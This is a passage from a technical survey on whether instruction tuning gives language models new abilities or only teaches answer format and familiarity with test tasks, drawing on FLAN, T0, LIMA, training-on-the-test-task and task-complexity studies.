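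A tuned model's lead over a larger untuned model shrinks when the untuned model gets a suitable prompt. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the tuned 1-billion-parameter model scored 43.7 without any examples. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.1 without examples and 43.4 with a few solved examples in its prompt.

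## Whether higher scores mean new ability or familiarity with the test

A benchmark score can rise after instruction tuning for at least three reasons: the model may have gained a new ability, it may have already had the ability and learned only how to present its answers, or the tuning data may have resembled the test so closely that tuning amounted to practice for it. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

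| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| New ability | The tuned model keeps its lead after other models get the same practice, and more data keep helping |
| Answer format | A few examples, or a suitable prompt, produce most of the gain |
| Practice on similar tasks | The gain disappears when every model practises on tasks like the test |

### How strict the held-out tests are

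Researchers try to rule out familiarity as the cause of higher scores by testing models on tasks left out of the tuning data, but they use different criteria for which tasks count as left out.

| Study | Left out of the tuning data | Related material that stayed in |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Every dataset in the tested cluster, and sometimes a neighbouring cluster | Classification tasks from other clusters, with the same kind of options list |
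| T0 | Four types of task, and the datasets on which OpenAI had tested GPT-3 | Paraphrase datasets, which resemble entailment |
| Flan 2022 | MMLU and BBH | Science exams and other multiple-choice questions |

FLAN's rule for excluding related tasks from training is the strictest. To test the model on reading questions that need common sense, Wei, Bosma and colleagues removed both the reading and the commonsense clusters from training. But they added the OPTIONS list of possible answers to classification tasks in every cluster, so a model tested on entailment had plenty of practice at picking an answer from such a list, even though it had never trained on entailment.

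Sanh and colleagues grouped T0's datasets by task format rather than required skill, and they acknowledge that the categories are fuzzy. For example, "commonsense" datasets range from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. The researchers held out sentence completion partly because it may be too similar to entailment. With this grouping, the same skill can still appear in both the training and test data in different forms.

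Flan 2022 excludes two benchmarks from its tuning data but includes tasks of the same types. The data contain ARC's science questions and a set of middle-school science exams, while MMLU's subjects range from elementary to professional level. The table uses two invented questions to show how similar a tuning example can be to a test question.

| | Tuning example in the style of ARC | Test question in the style of MMLU |
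|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these is the best conductor of electricity? | An engineer needs a wire with as little resistance as possible. Which material is best? |
| Options | (A) rubber (B) copper (C) glass (D) wood | (A) nylon (B) porcelain (C) copper (D) graphite |
| Target | (B) | (C) |

The tuning example could help by teaching the model that copper conducts well, giving it practice at comparing four options, and showing it that the answer should be a single letter. The practice and the answer format would also help the model with an MMLU question about contract law, but the fact about copper would not.

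None of this is contamination in the usual sense, because the test questions never appear in the tuning data and a search for copied text would not find them. Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from their mixture but did not run a version without multiple-choice tasks, so their results do not show how much of Flan-T5's MMLU score depends on practice with such tasks.

### Giving every model the same practice

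In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of training on test-like tasks in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They do not consider such training cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing scores.

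They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report adding instruction data to pre-training or choosing pre-training data by benchmark results. They then fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pre-training, and $r$ is the score from guessing. Scores start to rise above $r$ when $\log C$ passes $c_e$, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which they rise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise.

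For MMLU, every model was trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, the models were trained on about 600,000 mathematics examples.

| Test | Newer models' lead before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | Not significant |
| GSM8K | 19 points | Not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, usual scoring | Not significant | – |
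| ARC and HellaSwag, rewritten like MMLU | Roughly as large as on MMLU | Not significant |
| MMLU, scored without listing the options | Not significant | – |

The last three rows are the most revealing. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by rank classification, with no list of options in the prompt. Newer models had no clear lead under this method, but they had one when the same questions came with lettered options. They therefore seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more.

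*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also suggests that multiple choice is partly a separate skill. It tracked when facts became available during pre-training. Sentence completion started to work at about 70,000 steps and multiple choice at about 99,000, while a negated form of multiple choice took until 868,000.

As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The gap was much like the one between newer and older models, and it disappeared when both versions were fine-tuned further on the task data. Giving all 56 models the same fine-tuning also changed their ranking. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21.

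The same adjustment makes improvements with size look less sudden. Without practice, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU until about $10^{22}$ operations of pre-training, roughly the scale of the open model Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line in the logarithm of pre-training compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses the effect of fine-tuning on smaller models to predict when an ability will appear in few-shot tests.

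Giving models equal practice is an imperfect test of ability because the practice can also teach them. The GSM8K practice data contain about 200 million tokens of mathematics, and each model trained on them three times. The older models may have caught up because they learned mathematics, not just because they got used to the test. The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret because the lead appeared or disappeared depending on how the same questions were presented.

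The closest equivalent to this adjustment for T5 is an experiment by Longpre and colleagues, who fine-tuned both T5 and Flan-T5 on individual tasks. Flan-T5 still scored higher on the tasks held out from its instruction tuning, so its advantage did not come only from familiarity with those tasks. However, Flan-T5 had already been trained on entailment, which weakens this evidence.

### Evidence that tuning mainly teaches a format

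*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for the format explanation. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later tuning teaches it which style to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the tuning.

LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on 1,000 examples: 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 200 written by the researchers, and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. People compared its replies to 300 requests with those of other systems, and judged LIMA's reply as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

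These results show that a few examples can turn a strong base model into a good chatbot. They are weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, because the requests were for things like travel plans and advice, where style matters a lot. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree, and do not measure how much of the effect of tuning is superficial.

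In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model write 1,000 replies and checked how its untuned version ranked the chosen token at each position. The untuned model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The other 7.8% were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and words that begin a refusal.

This method probably makes the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the untuned model received the tuned model's reply so far, so it never had to start an answer or keep one on track. A few different tokens can also matter a lot if, for example, they determine whether a model works through a problem or guesses.

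Lin and colleagues tested whether prompting could replace tuning by giving untuned models a general instruction and three solved examples in the style of a chatbot. On their own set of requests, the prompted models matched or beat some tuned ones, including Llama-2-70b-chat. But *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that this prompt fell short of instruction tuning on MT-Bench, a test of chat replies, especially with stronger base models. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap.

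In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained some models on LIMA's replies with the instructions deleted and others on a single narrow task. The table shows how often each model's replies to general requests beat those of the same base model with ordinary instruction tuning. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
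|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Replies without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only on poems could still write a biography when asked. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to a link between instructions and replies that existed before tuning. The untuned Llama-2 gave the right reply a higher probability than a reply meant for a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. However, the untuned model gave even more probability to text that was not a reply, such as another request.

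Even three hand-written rules brought out some of this behaviour in the untuned Llama-2. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the reply, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. With them, the model won 24.4% of comparisons.

The base models may have already seen instructions in pre-training, though OLMo makes this less likely because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data. A win rate of 24% means losing about three comparisons out of four, so the narrow tasks and the rules produced only a basic version of the behaviour.

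The format explanation fits these models better than it fits T0. T0 beat the untuned T5-LM even when both were scored by rank classification, which always produces a valid answer.

### Evidence that tuning can teach more than a format

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with definite answers. They tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself.

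| Test | Tuned on LIMA | Tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| SubQA (questions that take several steps) | 21% | 36% |

They also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of models tuned on different amounts of data. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the format explanation predicts, but errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

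$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Each tenfold increase in data therefore multiplied the score by about the same factor, within the range of up to 10,000 examples that they tested.

These results are strong evidence that a thousand general examples do not bring out everything a model can learn to do. However, practice could still explain the higher scores, because the task examples came from the same benchmarks as the test questions.

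In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) give models practice without giving them solutions. They first apply reinforcement learning to one question with a known answer, which introduces the format. The model then answers each benchmark question several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. If ten of sixteen attempts give 12, those ten earn the reward even if 12 is wrong. This can make a model more consistent, but it supplies no outside knowledge. When they trained on only half of a benchmark, scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not simply overfitted to the training questions.

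The researchers gave the same practice to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that others had tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions had led the base model by an average of 27 points. After practice, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat some of the tuned versions. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead on several benchmarks.

The distilled model, which had trained on solutions from a much stronger model, is the best evidence here for a new ability because it kept its lead after a procedure designed to remove the effect of familiarity. The other results suggest that not every gain reflects better reasoning, although Qwen2.5-Math was already specialized in mathematics and may have had unusually little left to learn. A smaller test on Llama models showed a similar pattern.

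Whether tuning teaches something new seems to depend on what the examples contain. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that supervised tuning may only make existing behaviour more likely, but that good enough demonstrations can also teach behaviour the model would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning can also do either. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a small amount of fine-tuning on form alone was enough to teach the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the structure of an answer, and that its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed.

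Part of the dispute is about words. If knowledge is "already in" a model but takes a great deal of training to bring out, both sides can claim to be right. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the phrase with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

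$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The measure is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, so the measure puts all three ways of adapting a model on one scale. No one can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on it.

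Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. But a model with only pre-training often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best score, and post-training cut that amount by several orders of magnitude. So pre-training makes strong performance possible, as the hypothesis claims, but achieving it can take far more information than teaching a model a style would.

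### Academic tasks and open-ended requests

Success on unseen academic tasks does not guarantee useful replies to ordinary requests. OpenAI tested this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. It tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and had people rate the replies to real users' prompts on a scale of 1 to 7. The tuned models did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and worse than InstructGPT. One reason, according to the paper, is that public language datasets do not reflect how people use such models.

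The gap between Flan and ShareGPT data on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests is part of a wider pattern. The table shows more of Wang, Ivison and colleagues' results with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

| Tuning data | Average length of a target answer | MMLU | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 39 | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Reasoning data with rationales | 53 | 44.2 | 6.0% |
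| Dolly (new examples written by people) | 91 | 45.6 | 13.7% |
| GPT4-Alpaca (answers written by OpenAI models) | 162 | 46.9 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant (conversations written by people) | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5% |

All three collections built from academic datasets win 6% of comparisons or less, although two of them have the highest MMLU scores in the table. Open Assistant wins 58.1%, but its MMLU score is only one point above the untuned model's 42.3. An MMLU score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle open-ended requests. Longpre and colleagues note that training on human feedback has improved open-ended replies but worsened performance on many traditional language tasks.

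Preference scores can be just as misleading about ability. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o compare replies to GSM8K problems. It preferred the model tuned on LIMA 84.4% of the time and the model tuned on mathematics 0.24% of the time, although the mathematics-tuned model solved three times as many problems.
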